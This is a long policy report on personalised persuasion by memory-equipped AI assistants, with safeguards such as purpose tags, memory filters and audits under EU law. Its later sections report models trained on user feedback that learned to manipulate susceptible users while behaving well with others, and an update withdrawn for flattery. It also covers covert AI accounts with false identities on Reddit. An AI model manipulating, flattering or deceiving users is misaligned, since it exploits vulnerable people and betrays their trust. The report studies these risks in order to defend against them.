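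The comparison is with human debaters who had no personal facts, so both the debater and the data differ. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the facts, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). By the same formula, GPT-4 with the facts would win about 60% of unequal contests against GPT-4 without them, but the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 69%. The experiment is too small to show whether the facts helped a lot or not at all.

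Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had personal facts about their opponents. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, their odds of persuading an opponent were 15.7% lower than those of debaters without the facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other researchers have already misread the larger figure. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate how many participants they needed, and described it as an increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization". They then had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's profile, and without untailored versions for comparison, the experiment can't measure what tailoring added. But GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, so giving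 a model a reader's profile doesn't guarantee that its texts will persuade better than a neutral one. A small model that the team had trained on persuasive arguments did 0.3 standard deviations better than the same model before that training.

### Advertisements, political messages and donations

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) comes closer to Marta's loan offer. In its first experiment, 400 people compared ads written by a language model with ads by human experts, all tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second experiment, with 800 people, the ads instead used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, and participants preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time.

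Neither experiment compared a tailored ad with an untailored one, so neither establishes that general appeals work better than personal ones. The results show that AI can write tailored copy about as well as an expert. This matters to a company mainly because it could afford a different ad for every user.

Studies comparing tailored and generic messages disagree. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, put user data into GPT-4's prompts and found that the political messages it wrote were persuasive, but not detectably more so than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for customized messages on controversial American issues. By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative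 AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with a total of 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political ads matched to personality, which Salvi and colleagues describe as slight.

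Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. The appeals were tailored to the reader's group, tailored to a different kind of person, or generic. In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, which used appeals from new human writers but the same AI-written ones, a tailored appeal raised 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

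| Study | People | Data used for tailoring | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Starting opinion and reasons; sometimes nine further details | AI without the data | Agreement, 0–100 | 0.43 points more (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | AI without the facts | Agreement after a debate, 1–5 | Odds 48.7% higher (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
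| Meguellati and colleagues, first experiment | 400 | Personality trait | Human ads tailored to the same trait | Choice between ads | 51.1% chose the AI's ad; effect of tailoring not tested |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Psychological profile | Untailored AI messages | Several measures of influence | Tailored messages more influential |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic appeals by people and AI | Share of a ten-cent bonus | No significant difference |
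| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | The same | The same, with new human writers | Share of a ten-cent bonus | 13.7% against 11.1% |

### Why the results differ

How much tailoring helps depends partly on the generic message it is compared with. Tailoring can only add what a good general argument leaves out, and recent models write good general arguments. In the second donation experiment, readers rated the AI's generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its tailored ones at 4.93. A study that compares tailored messages with a dull generic one will therefore tend to find a larger benefit than a study that uses the best generic message the model can write.

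The studies also used different data from what an assistant might have. Most gave the model a few labels, such as "older, male, right-leaning and religious", from which it could infer little about why one particular person might change their mind. Marta's assistant might know that she owes money and was awake at two in the morning. None of the experiments in the table gave a model facts that intimate. The closest were the participants' own reasons, used in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those reasons helped about as little as the other data, but they concerned the issue under discussion, so they might well have come up in the conversation anyway.

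Inaccurate data can make an assistant less persuasive. Caffier and colleagues found that readers rated AI appeals written for the wrong kind of person at 4.55, well below both generic and correctly tailored appeals. An assistant that wrongly remembers Marta as a religious pensioner would probably persuade her less than one that remembers nothing.

The topic may also matter. People have often already heard the main arguments about immigration or taxes, and may hold their opinions as part of a political identity. A choice between two subscription plans may be easier to influence. Some targeting can work even in politics. MIT News' *Study* reports that an MIT-led team found that targeting messages had a substantial advantage when a campaign was arguing a single issue, but that finer tailoring had limited added benefit.

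Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. A reader may call a message persuasive without changing their opinion, or change their opinion without spending anything. None of these experiments measured whether someone kept a subscription or took out a loan.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warned against reading too much into their result. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and expected that later work might find an advantage they had missed. The much larger experiment that followed found a small one.

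### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

The most striking result so far comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), a small experiment with signals that participants didn't know they were giving. The 24 participants, recruited through a university, each wore a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list, on subjects such as education and the cost of living.

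In two of the four conversations, software passed the chatbot a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting levels. The headset looked and felt the same in all four. After the second conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read these signals, although it received them in only one of the remaining two.

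While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across both halves of the study, people's opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). The average extra movement was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the advantage could be substantial or close to nothing.

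#### What the sensing condition changed

With sensing on, the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. The researchers removed both the signals and these instructions when sensing was off. The instructions alone might have made the chatbot more persuasive, for instance by making it sound more confident. The transcripts give this some support, since 68% of replies with sensing contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it.

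A pilot study tested the signals and the instructions separately and together. Four researchers judged whether replies adapted to emotion, without knowing how they were produced. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the instructions seem to have little visible effect on replies without some data. But the pilot measured style, not persuasion, and nobody checked whether the chatbot had identified anyone's emotions correctly, so it may have adapted to feelings people didn't have.

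A better test would keep the instructions the same and give the chatbot either the participant's own signals or someone else's recorded signals. If both versions persuaded equally well, the benefit would come from the instructions. The assistant could then use the same confident style on Marta without measuring anything.

### Whether disclosure protects people

After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining advantage could be chance. But the disclosure may not have caused the drop. Because people can't forget what they have been told, the disclosure always came halfway through, after participants had argued with the chatbot twice and used up two of their chosen topics. The ratings fell suddenly at that point instead of drifting down, which fits an effect of disclosure, but the design can't separate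 that effect from other changes over time. To do that, researchers would have to tell one group at the start and another only at the end.

The disclosure did not clearly change how much people's opinions moved. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect, but a lack of change would make sense, because a person who learns that a chatbot is measuring them may think less of it and still find its argument hard to answer. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

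In three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) warned people when a political ad was tailored to their personality, but the tailored ads were still more persuasive than untailored ones. In work that Meguellati and colleagues cite, users often didn't notice personalized ads in a chatbot's replies, and they trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labeled.

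A notice could therefore help Marta decide whether to confide in the assistant at all, and it may make her more suspicious of its advice. But the evidence gives little reason to expect it to cancel the effect of a reply tailored to her.

### Predicting what will persuade someone

A company could also use a person's history to predict which argument will work before sending any. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and give a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The average post in their data came with 784 earlier posts and comments by its author.

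The system first writes a question about the author that might matter to the argument, such as whether they put personal autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. It then searches the author's history for relevant entries and summarises them in a profile, which another model uses to predict whether a comment will earn a delta. The deltas also served as training data, so nobody had to label which facts about a person were useful. A company that owns an assistant could use subscription renewals as training data in the same way.

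With Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 is high only when a system finds most of the successful comments with few false alarms. The chance that the system would rank a random successful comment above a random unsuccessful one rose less, from 65% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%.

Ordinary summaries of a person's history did much worse. Three standard kinds of summary cut the F1 score of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 25% to between 8% and 11%. A list of facts about Marta is therefore not necessarily a guide to persuading her, although a company can train software to turn it into one. Park and colleagues only predicted reactions to comments that people had already written, and did not test whether the profiles could help a model write more persuasive ones.

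*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments written by models, but on simulated people. Ten models tried to persuade a character played by another language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, which also scored the results. When the persuaders could read the character's profile, their persuasion scores rose by 18.24% on average. This is much larger than the effects in human experiments, and the method may explain why. The simulated person acts out the profile, so an argument built on the profile is likely to succeed. Real people don't follow a written description of themselves so closely. In a check with five human participants, scores from real and simulated conversations were only moderately correlated.

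#### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView without telling its users. The accounts replied to people's opinions, and some claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one version, a second model guessed the person's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts to help tailor the reply to that person.

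An unpublished draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The tailored comments did only slightly better than generic AI comments, a result consistent with most of the survey experiments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. They also argued that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be in a real setting, and that they could not have learned this from people who knew about the test. The moderators answered that their members had not agreed to be research subjects. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

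The people on this forum had asked strangers to change their minds, but they still objected to deception and to software that searched their old posts for ways to influence them. Wanting to be persuaded about one thing doesn't show which methods or data a person would accept, so Marta's request for help with smoking leaves that question open.

### Months of real memory

No published experiment seems to have given an assistant months of a real user's memories and measured whether it became better at persuading that user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, comes closest. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither.

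After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to follow the advice than people in the group without personalization. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so the cause was probably its instructions on how to personalize. Willingness then rose in every group, but no faster in the memory group than in the group without personalization. People also felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whether or not it remembered them.

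Memory may have had two subtler effects. In a task at the end of the study, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster, even though they didn't report being more open than the others. Both findings need to be replicated, because they come from exploratory analyses that Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. If the second finding holds, memory would help a company collect more data that it could use for persuasion.

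The chatbot gave advice rather than arguing for a fixed conclusion, and five days is short, since trust, habit and dependence could take months to form. A company could also learn from its own attempts to persuade a user. *MERIT* (November 2026) describes a memory for persuasive conversations with the same persona over several years. The memory stores how much the persona trusts the assistant, which strategies have worked and how the persona makes concessions. Current assistants mostly store facts and preferences. A record that Marta gave in twice when the assistant mentioned her children would be a different kind of data, and we can learn almost nothing about how well it would work from the experiments with age and party membership.

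### What a small average effect means

A company might want an effect that a psychologist would call trivial. If it had 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and tailored replies raised the renewal rate from 90% to 90.4%, 200,000 more people would stay and the company would take in another $4 million a month. These figures are invented, and a fraction of a point on an opinion scale can't be converted into renewals.

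They also show why outsiders might never see it. To detect a difference d in a rate p, an experiment needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group, which with p = 0.9 and d = 0.004 comes to 90,000. Few academic studies are that large, but the company could run the test on fewer than 1% of its subscribers.

An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. The 0.43-point average could result from everyone moving by 0.43 points, or from one person in fifty moving by 21.5 points and the rest not moving at all. If those few were people under strain, as Marta is, the average would be a poor measure of the harm.

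Research ethics limits how personalized persuasion can be studied. Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. That was reasonable, since nobody should test a loan offer on people in debt to see how many accept it. But it means the evidence is thinnest for the people and decisions that cause the most concern.

### Why a weak effect does not settle the question of permission

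The consequences for Marta are one of five factors in the compatibility test. If tailoring barely changes what she does, the consequences are milder, but she still didn't expect this use when she mentioned her debt. Using what she said to persuade her can therefore be a misuse even if it fails.

A weak effect can also count against a company that relies on legitimate interests, because the company has to show that it needs the data. It could still argue that a small gain matters at its scale, but it would have to weigh that gain against the privacy of everyone whose conversations it searched.

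The size of the effect matters more for deciding which rules would prevent the most harm. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded, the models shifted people's views by 15.9 points and made about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. An assistant that knows nothing about Marta could use the same method to sell her the plan, so limiting the use of her data would not stop it.

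## How a purpose limit can be built into an assistant and checked

A company that promises not to use Marta's debt to sell her a renewal can build that promise into its software at several points. The software can omit the debt from its memory, keep the information on her phone, withhold it from certain requests or delete it. These controls govern which data reaches the model, but not what the company has instructed or trained the model to do with that data, so someone also has to check the replies.

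### Purpose tags

A purpose tag is a machine-readable label, attached to data, that states the uses for which software may read it. Database engineers call the underlying idea purpose-based access control. They attach allowed and prohibited purposes to data, and the database modifies queries to respect them (*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, 2026).

In an assistant, the check would come between the memory store and the model. Let T(m) be the set of purposes for which software may read memory m, and let r be the purpose of the current request. The software selects

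M_r = {m ∈ M : r ∈ T(m)}

and joins only those memories to the user's question, so the model's input is [M_r ∥ q] instead of [M ∥ q].

Marta mentions her debt while asking for help with a budget, so the software stores "Marta is in debt" with the tag "budgeting". A month later she asks for a new budget. The software classifies the request as budgeting, finds the matching tag and gives the note to the model, which can use it to plan her repayments. When she asks whether she should keep her paid plan, the software classifies the request as "subscription". The debt note lacks that tag, so the software withholds it from the model, which answers from the plan's price and features.

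| Stored note | Allowed purposes | Budgeting request | Subscription request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta is in debt | Budgeting | Read | Withheld |
| Marta sleeps badly | Health advice | Withheld | Withheld |
| Marta likes short answers | All | Read | Read |
| Marta's plan renews on the 3rd | Budgeting, subscription | Read | Read |

Developers could instead leave every note in the input and tell the model which ones to disregard, which is easier to build but less reliable. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this on PersistBench's 200 questions with irrelevant memories. The model failed 42.5% of the time when the memories stayed in the input with annotations and an instruction to acknowledge them without adopting them. It failed 25.0% of the time when the only change was removing the memories that scored low for legitimate influence.

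Quoting the law to a model may not help much either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary office tasks that they could complete legally or illegally. In one task, a model working for a car insurer had to summarise a crash video, and it broke the test's rules if it also switched on voice detection. The models stayed within the rules in 38% to 55% of runs. Adding the relevant legal text to the instructions for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made a negligible difference. These are 2025 models, and the scoring ignored some justifications that the GDPR allows, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would break the law. A tag check works the same way however well the model follows instructions.

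Tags fail when the software misclassifies the data or the request. In an example from Meta (2026), a database field called "age" is personal data if it describes a person, but ordinary system data if it describes how long a computer keeps a temporary file. Free text is harder to classify because a sentence like "I've been up since the bank's letter came" can suggest debt and insomnia without mentioning either. If Marta asks, "Should I keep my plan, given what I owe?", tagging a stored note about her debt won't keep that information from the assistant, because her question already includes it.

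### Labels that follow data

A label on the original note is of little use if software copies the note without the label. Information flow control addresses this by making labels travel with the data. The best-documented example at a large technology company is Meta's Policy Zones.

Meta (2024) gives the example of a rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers first label the banana database. When a web request reads from it, the software flags the request because it has no purpose label. An engineer adds one, which creates a zone around the request, and the software then checks everywhere the request sends data. It finds two logs. The engineers label one so that the same rule covers it, and stop sending banana data to the other. Then they switch the zone from recording violations to blocking them.

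The main rule is that data derived from labelled data must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on its sources. If software combines memories a and b into a new one, c, then

T(c) ⊆ T(a) ∩ T(b).

Suppose the assistant merges "Marta is in debt" and "Marta sleeps badly" into a note that she lies awake over money. The first note may be used only for budgeting and the second only for health advice. The merged note may be used only for purposes they share, and there are none, so no request may read it. This protects Marta, but as such restrictions pile up, useful data becomes unusable. Meta's engineers call a version of this problem label creep. They handle it through reclassification, in which an engineer declares that a particular data flow no longer carries the restricted information. Each such decision could remove a label that should have stayed.

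Meta (2025) extends the system to AI training. A training job that reads labelled data takes on the label, and so does the model it produces. Meta's example is a spam filter trained on message metadata such as delivery times. If an assistant's provider did the same with Marta's chats, a model trained on them would carry their restrictions, and the sales system could not load it. The software checks whole jobs instead of individual rows, and engineers can override the labels it infers. Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and examines tens of millions of data flows a day, so a company of its size can evidently track labels at this scale. These are Meta's own figures, and they measure how much the system checks, not how many misuses it prevents.

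In October 2025, Meta described how it was extending this infrastructure to generative AI, using its AI glasses as the example (Meta, 2025). That same month, it announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose ads. The two are consistent because Policy Zones enforces whatever list of allowed purposes the company writes, so it allows data to be used for advertising if the list includes it.

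Assistants built by others may not have this protection for memory. According to *SAFE-Mem* (2026), research on information flow control for AI agents has either treated memory as trusted or left it out.

### Separate stores

A simpler approach is to give each part of life its own memory, as Claude does for projects. If Marta keeps her budget in one project and asks about her plan in another, the software searches only the second project's memory. This approach doesn't need a classifier, and she can understand it without reading a policy. But she has to ask each question in the right place, and the approach fails if the company builds a general profile from all the memories.

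Large companies have found it hard to keep data separated by purpose. Meta explains that access lists require engineers to split data physically, so each dataset has one purpose, and then to audit the datasets often. An assistant for one person has far fewer data stores, so this approach suits it better.

Separating memories by purpose has to involve keeping unrelated ones out of the model's input. In one comparison, Liu and Ding sorted memories under headings for different areas of life but still gave the model all of them. They detected no significant improvement over an unsorted list.

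### Filters on what is remembered

A company can also limit what enters memory. For *What should AI forget?* (October 2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues first asked 146 people in the United States what they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The researchers derived 15 categories from the 179 incidents people described. Some, such as health and ideological beliefs, resemble the GDPR's special categories. Others are not on the GDPR's list, including financial information, negative self-image, conflicts with colleagues or friends, and emotionally vulnerable disclosures such as shame or loneliness. Several of these additions would help someone find a person's weak points.

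The team then built a filter called FENCE. The user chooses which categories to protect, and all 15 are on by default. A small model on the researchers' own machine reads each message. If it finds information in a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user decides otherwise. The assistant can still use the information for the rest of that conversation.

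To test the classification, three researchers labelled 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic. The local model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught 82% of the cases that belonged in a category, and 68% of its flags were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, caught 94%, and 66% of its flags were right. So the local model would let almost a fifth of protected details into memory, and both models would often block harmless details.

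Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory settings page. Their median rating for how well they understood the memory's behaviour rose from 3.5 with the ordinary page to 4.5 with FENCE, and their median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. The reduction in mental effort was not statistically significant. With the ordinary page, only three of the 15 found the memory controls unaided, and seven asked the assistant to forget instead. The sample was very small and each session lasted about an hour, so the study is better evidence that current controls are hard to find than that people would keep using FENCE.

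The filter is too broad for Marta. Her debt falls under finances and her sleep under health, so the assistant would remember neither, and next month she would have to explain her budget again. Some participants similarly complained that one sensitive remark shouldn't exclude a long conversation full of useful context. Xu and colleagues also left the provider's own use of data, such as training and internal access, out of scope. Their prototype still sent each message to Google's model for an answer.

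*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) derives a finer-grained limit from the user's request. If someone asks whether they have a meeting reminder, an agent may need to read a notification containing a name, a place and a phone number, but the user asked only for a yes or no. The system turns the request into a short program that specifies what the agent may look for and what it may save, and then saves only "yes" or "no". If Marta asked whether she could afford a holiday in June, the system could save the answer without saving the debt behind it.

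In 1,200 test cases, Purpose IR kept out unauthorised content 99.6% of the time and preserved what the task needed 83.3% of the time. It did both in 83.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for the best of the other privacy-protecting methods. It has difficulty interpreting complicated requests. On 300 requests that combined several steps, it produced the right program for 194 with the small model it uses to interpret requests, and for 288 with a much larger one.

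Filters can also work later, when software retrieves memories for a particular question. Many filters select memories by relevance, which would let Marta's debt through for a question about her plan. Liu and Ding compared a relevance filter with one that also screens memories by the kind of claim they make and whom the question is about. On factual questions where a stored preference could distort the answer, the model answered incorrectly 45.2% of the time with no filter, 45.5% with the relevance filter and 20.4% with the second. But with the second filter, the share of cases in which the assistant failed to apply a preference it should have used rose from 14.7% to 20.0%.

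### Processing on the user's device

If the company never learns about Marta's debt, it can't use that information for sales. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to withhold private details while keeping the benefits of cloud memory. A small model on the user's device finds these details and replaces each with a placeholder that shows its type. "I owe Northbank €8,000" might become "I owe BANK_1 AMOUNT_1". The cloud service stores and processes the placeholders, and the device puts the real values back when the reply arrives.

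The system sorts information into four levels. From highest to lowest, they cover passwords and other credentials; sensitive records, such as those on health and finances; details that identify a person; and general preferences, habits and self-descriptions that are not diagnoses. Users can choose which of the top three levels to hide, but the device always sends the lowest level unprotected.

The researchers trained and tested the system mainly on synthetic conversations, half in Chinese and half in English. Their best model had an F1 score of 86.0% at finding private details, compared with 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then measured how well three memory systems answered questions about the user. Hiding all three upper levels lowered accuracy by 0.71 to 1.60 percentage points. Replacing the same details with asterisks lowered it by 8 to 42 points, because the memory system could no longer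 distinguish one type of detail from another.

The design protects Marta well against a data breach but much less well against persuasion. The company would not learn the amount or the lender, but it could still see that she owes something. It could also see her habits, and a note that she responds well to reassurance would probably count as a preference. If the company moved the whole assistant onto her phone, no private details would have to leave the phone, but the company would still write the software, which could use what it knows about her debt to sell her a renewal without sending that information anywhere.

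### Deletion

To fully delete information about the debt, the company has to find every copy and everything it derived from them, including the merged note about lying awake. Labels that follow data make this easier because they record where the data went. Without them, engineers have to search for text that may no longer contain the word "debt".

Removing Marta's conversation from a trained model is harder, because training doesn't store it in one place. Training makes small changes to millions or billions of numbers, and other people's conversations change the same numbers. The surest remedy is to train the model again without her data. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. Engineers divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. To remove Marta's data, they retrain only the model that used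 the part containing it. Other methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer reproduces particular information, but MemPrivacy cites evidence that attackers can sometimes recover the information by rephrasing a question or examining the model's internal layers.

Even perfect removal of her data may do little to limit persuasion. A reward model that has learned from 50,000 conversations which replies lead to renewals will work almost as well without hers. Deletion protects her from a model that retains her information, but only removing the model itself would eliminate what it learned from everyone. An exception would be a model adapted to a single account's history, which Sampson and Bogen think a company could conceivably make. Deleting that adapted version would remove most of what it had learned about her.

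### When one reply both helps and persuades

The tags in the table stop the company from using Marta's debt to promote its plan. They also stop the assistant from telling her that someone in her position should probably cancel. Suppose she allows it to use the debt for advice about all her spending, and asks which subscriptions to drop. The tags now let the model use everything it needs to answer, which is the debt note and the price of each subscription, including its own provider's plan. In one call, with the same data, the model produces useful advice to drop two streaming services and the gym, along with a sales pitch that the assistant is worth keeping because it will help her feel calmer about money.

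The reply y comes from a probability distribution,

y ~ P_θ(y | s, M_r, q),

where s stands for the company's instructions, θ for the trained model, and M_r and q, as before, for the permitted memories and the question. Access control restricts M_r and nothing else. The pitch can come from s, if the company told the model to mention the plan's benefits, or from θ, if training favoured replies that kept people subscribed. No tag on the debt note can permit the first half of the reply and forbid the second.

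Purpose IR has the same limit by design, since it governs which information may be kept after a task but not how the agent performs the task. The certificates in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* let an agent take only the actions that the current request justifies. They also don't prove that later uses of the data comply.

A company can reduce the problem by using two separate model calls. The first receives the debt note but no instructions about the company's products, and it writes the advice. The second receives the promotional instructions but neither the note nor the conversation, and it writes a message that the screen labels as promotion. The promotional instructions in s then cannot influence the advice. Separating the calls does not change the model's parameters θ, so the company would also have to show that it had not trained the advising model to keep customers.

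### Training that rewards persuasion without declaring it

A company can train a persuasive assistant without anyone choosing persuasion as a purpose. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes replies more likely when they earn a higher reward. In simplified form, the engineers look for the model θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

the average reward R for reply y to input x, which includes the user's memories. Suppose R is 1 if the user is still subscribed after a month and 0 if not. Suppose also that among people with notes about money worries, 80% renew after a frank reply and 84% after a soothing one. Training will then favour soothing replies for those people. The engineers may have thought of R as a measure of satisfaction, and nothing in the formula mentions debt or persuasion.

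User ratings can have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Simulated users are easier to fool consistently than real ones, but the result shows why good average behaviour isn't enough.

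Purpose labels can help here if they cover the reward as well as the conversation. To train on renewals, engineers have to join chats to billing records, and software can block that join unless the company has declared a purpose that allows it. Ratings are harder to control because a thumbs-up is also a reasonable sign that an answer helped.

### An audit with and without memory

Outsiders can't see a provider's training objective, but they can compare replies. An audit of Marta's case could run as follows:

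1. Create pairs of test accounts with the same history, except that one mentions a debt and the other mentions a neutral fact of similar length.
2. In a new chat, ask both whether to keep the paid plan.
3. Repeat this many times with varied wording, because the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. Hide which account each reply came from, and have judges record whether it recommends keeping the plan, states the price and explains how to cancel.
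5. Ask the same questions about a rival's plan with similar features.

If the assistant can't access the debt note when handling subscription requests, as the company claims, its replies to the two accounts should follow the same distribution. A clear difference would show that information about the debt had reached the assistant anyway, perhaps through a general profile.

If the company allows the assistant to use the debt, the replies should differ, since good advice depends on what a person can afford. The test can then compare how the debt changes advice about the rival's plan and about the assistant's own. In an invented example, mentioning a debt cuts recommendations to keep the rival's plan from 60% to 30% but raises recommendations to keep the assistant's own plan from 60% to 65%. The 35-point gap between those changes would be hard to explain as concern for the user's budget.

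Liu and Ding's experiments show that such comparisons work in practice. In one task, the question came with evidence that contradicted a stored memory. The model followed the false memory in 91.7% of 300 cases when the memories were in its input, and never when they were removed. This comparison removed all the memories at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. An audit should therefore also swap one fact at a time.

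Asking the same questions in both versions makes the analysis more sensitive, because an auditor can focus on the questions whose outcome changed. In the comparison of annotated and removed memories, 83 of the 200 questions changed outcome, 59 for the better and 24 for the worse. If removal had made no difference, about half of the 83 should have changed in each direction, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

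Judging replies adds some error. Liu and Ding used a language model as the judge, and it agreed only fairly well with human labels (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An audit that might lead to a fine would need people to judge at least a sample of the replies.

### How many people an audit would need

Comparing replies is far cheaper than measuring what they do to people. Suppose researchers compare two groups of users and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If d is the effect in standard deviations, each group needs about

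n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 392 people in each group. An effect of 0.02 requires about 39,200, because an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many people. The two groups together would be slightly larger than all three of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments combined.

The measured extra effect of personalization, 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, may be smaller still. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be about 0.017 standard deviations, and a test would need around 53,000 people in each group to detect it.

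Replies are easier to test. An auditor also needs about 390 replies from each version to distinguish a version of the assistant that recommends the plan 50% of the time from one that recommends it 60% of the time, but software can collect those in an afternoon without exposing anyone to a sales pitch.

Such an audit can't prove that anyone was persuaded, because a reply can be slanted and still change nobody's decision. It can also miss persuasion. A difference too small for judges to notice could matter across millions of users. Test accounts don't have years of history or a tired voice, and a company might recognise them and treat them differently. The audit would also miss persuasion that doesn't depend on memory, since both versions would contain it. Purpose limitation often doesn't require proof of persuasion, but a comparison of replies would be only a start under the AI Act's ban on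 manipulation.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator can use a company's impact assessment as evidence, as well as the assistant's replies. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out this assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before the processing starts. An assessment of Marta's assistant should therefore name the reward used in training and explain how the software keeps sales requests away from private notes. Since January 2026, California has required a comparable risk assessment from businesses that process sensitive personal information.

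Under Article 58, European authorities can also order a company to hand over information, and they can audit the company and access its data and equipment. The most useful things to request would be the standing instructions, the tag rules, the training objective and the results of any experiments on renewals. The experiments matter most, because a company that has tested replies with and without personal data may already have a result that outside researchers would need 80,000 people to get.

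Logs would let an investigator reconstruct a single reply. A useful entry would record the request's declared purpose, the notes the software read or withheld, and the versions of the instructions and model it used. It could refer to notes by number so that the log doesn't duplicate Marta's secrets. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but a general assistant that doesn't infer emotions will usually fall outside that category. For ChatGPT, the Digital Services Act may be more useful once its duties for very large search engines apply. OpenAI must then pay for an independent audit every year and, if the Commission asks, explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tests them. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks.

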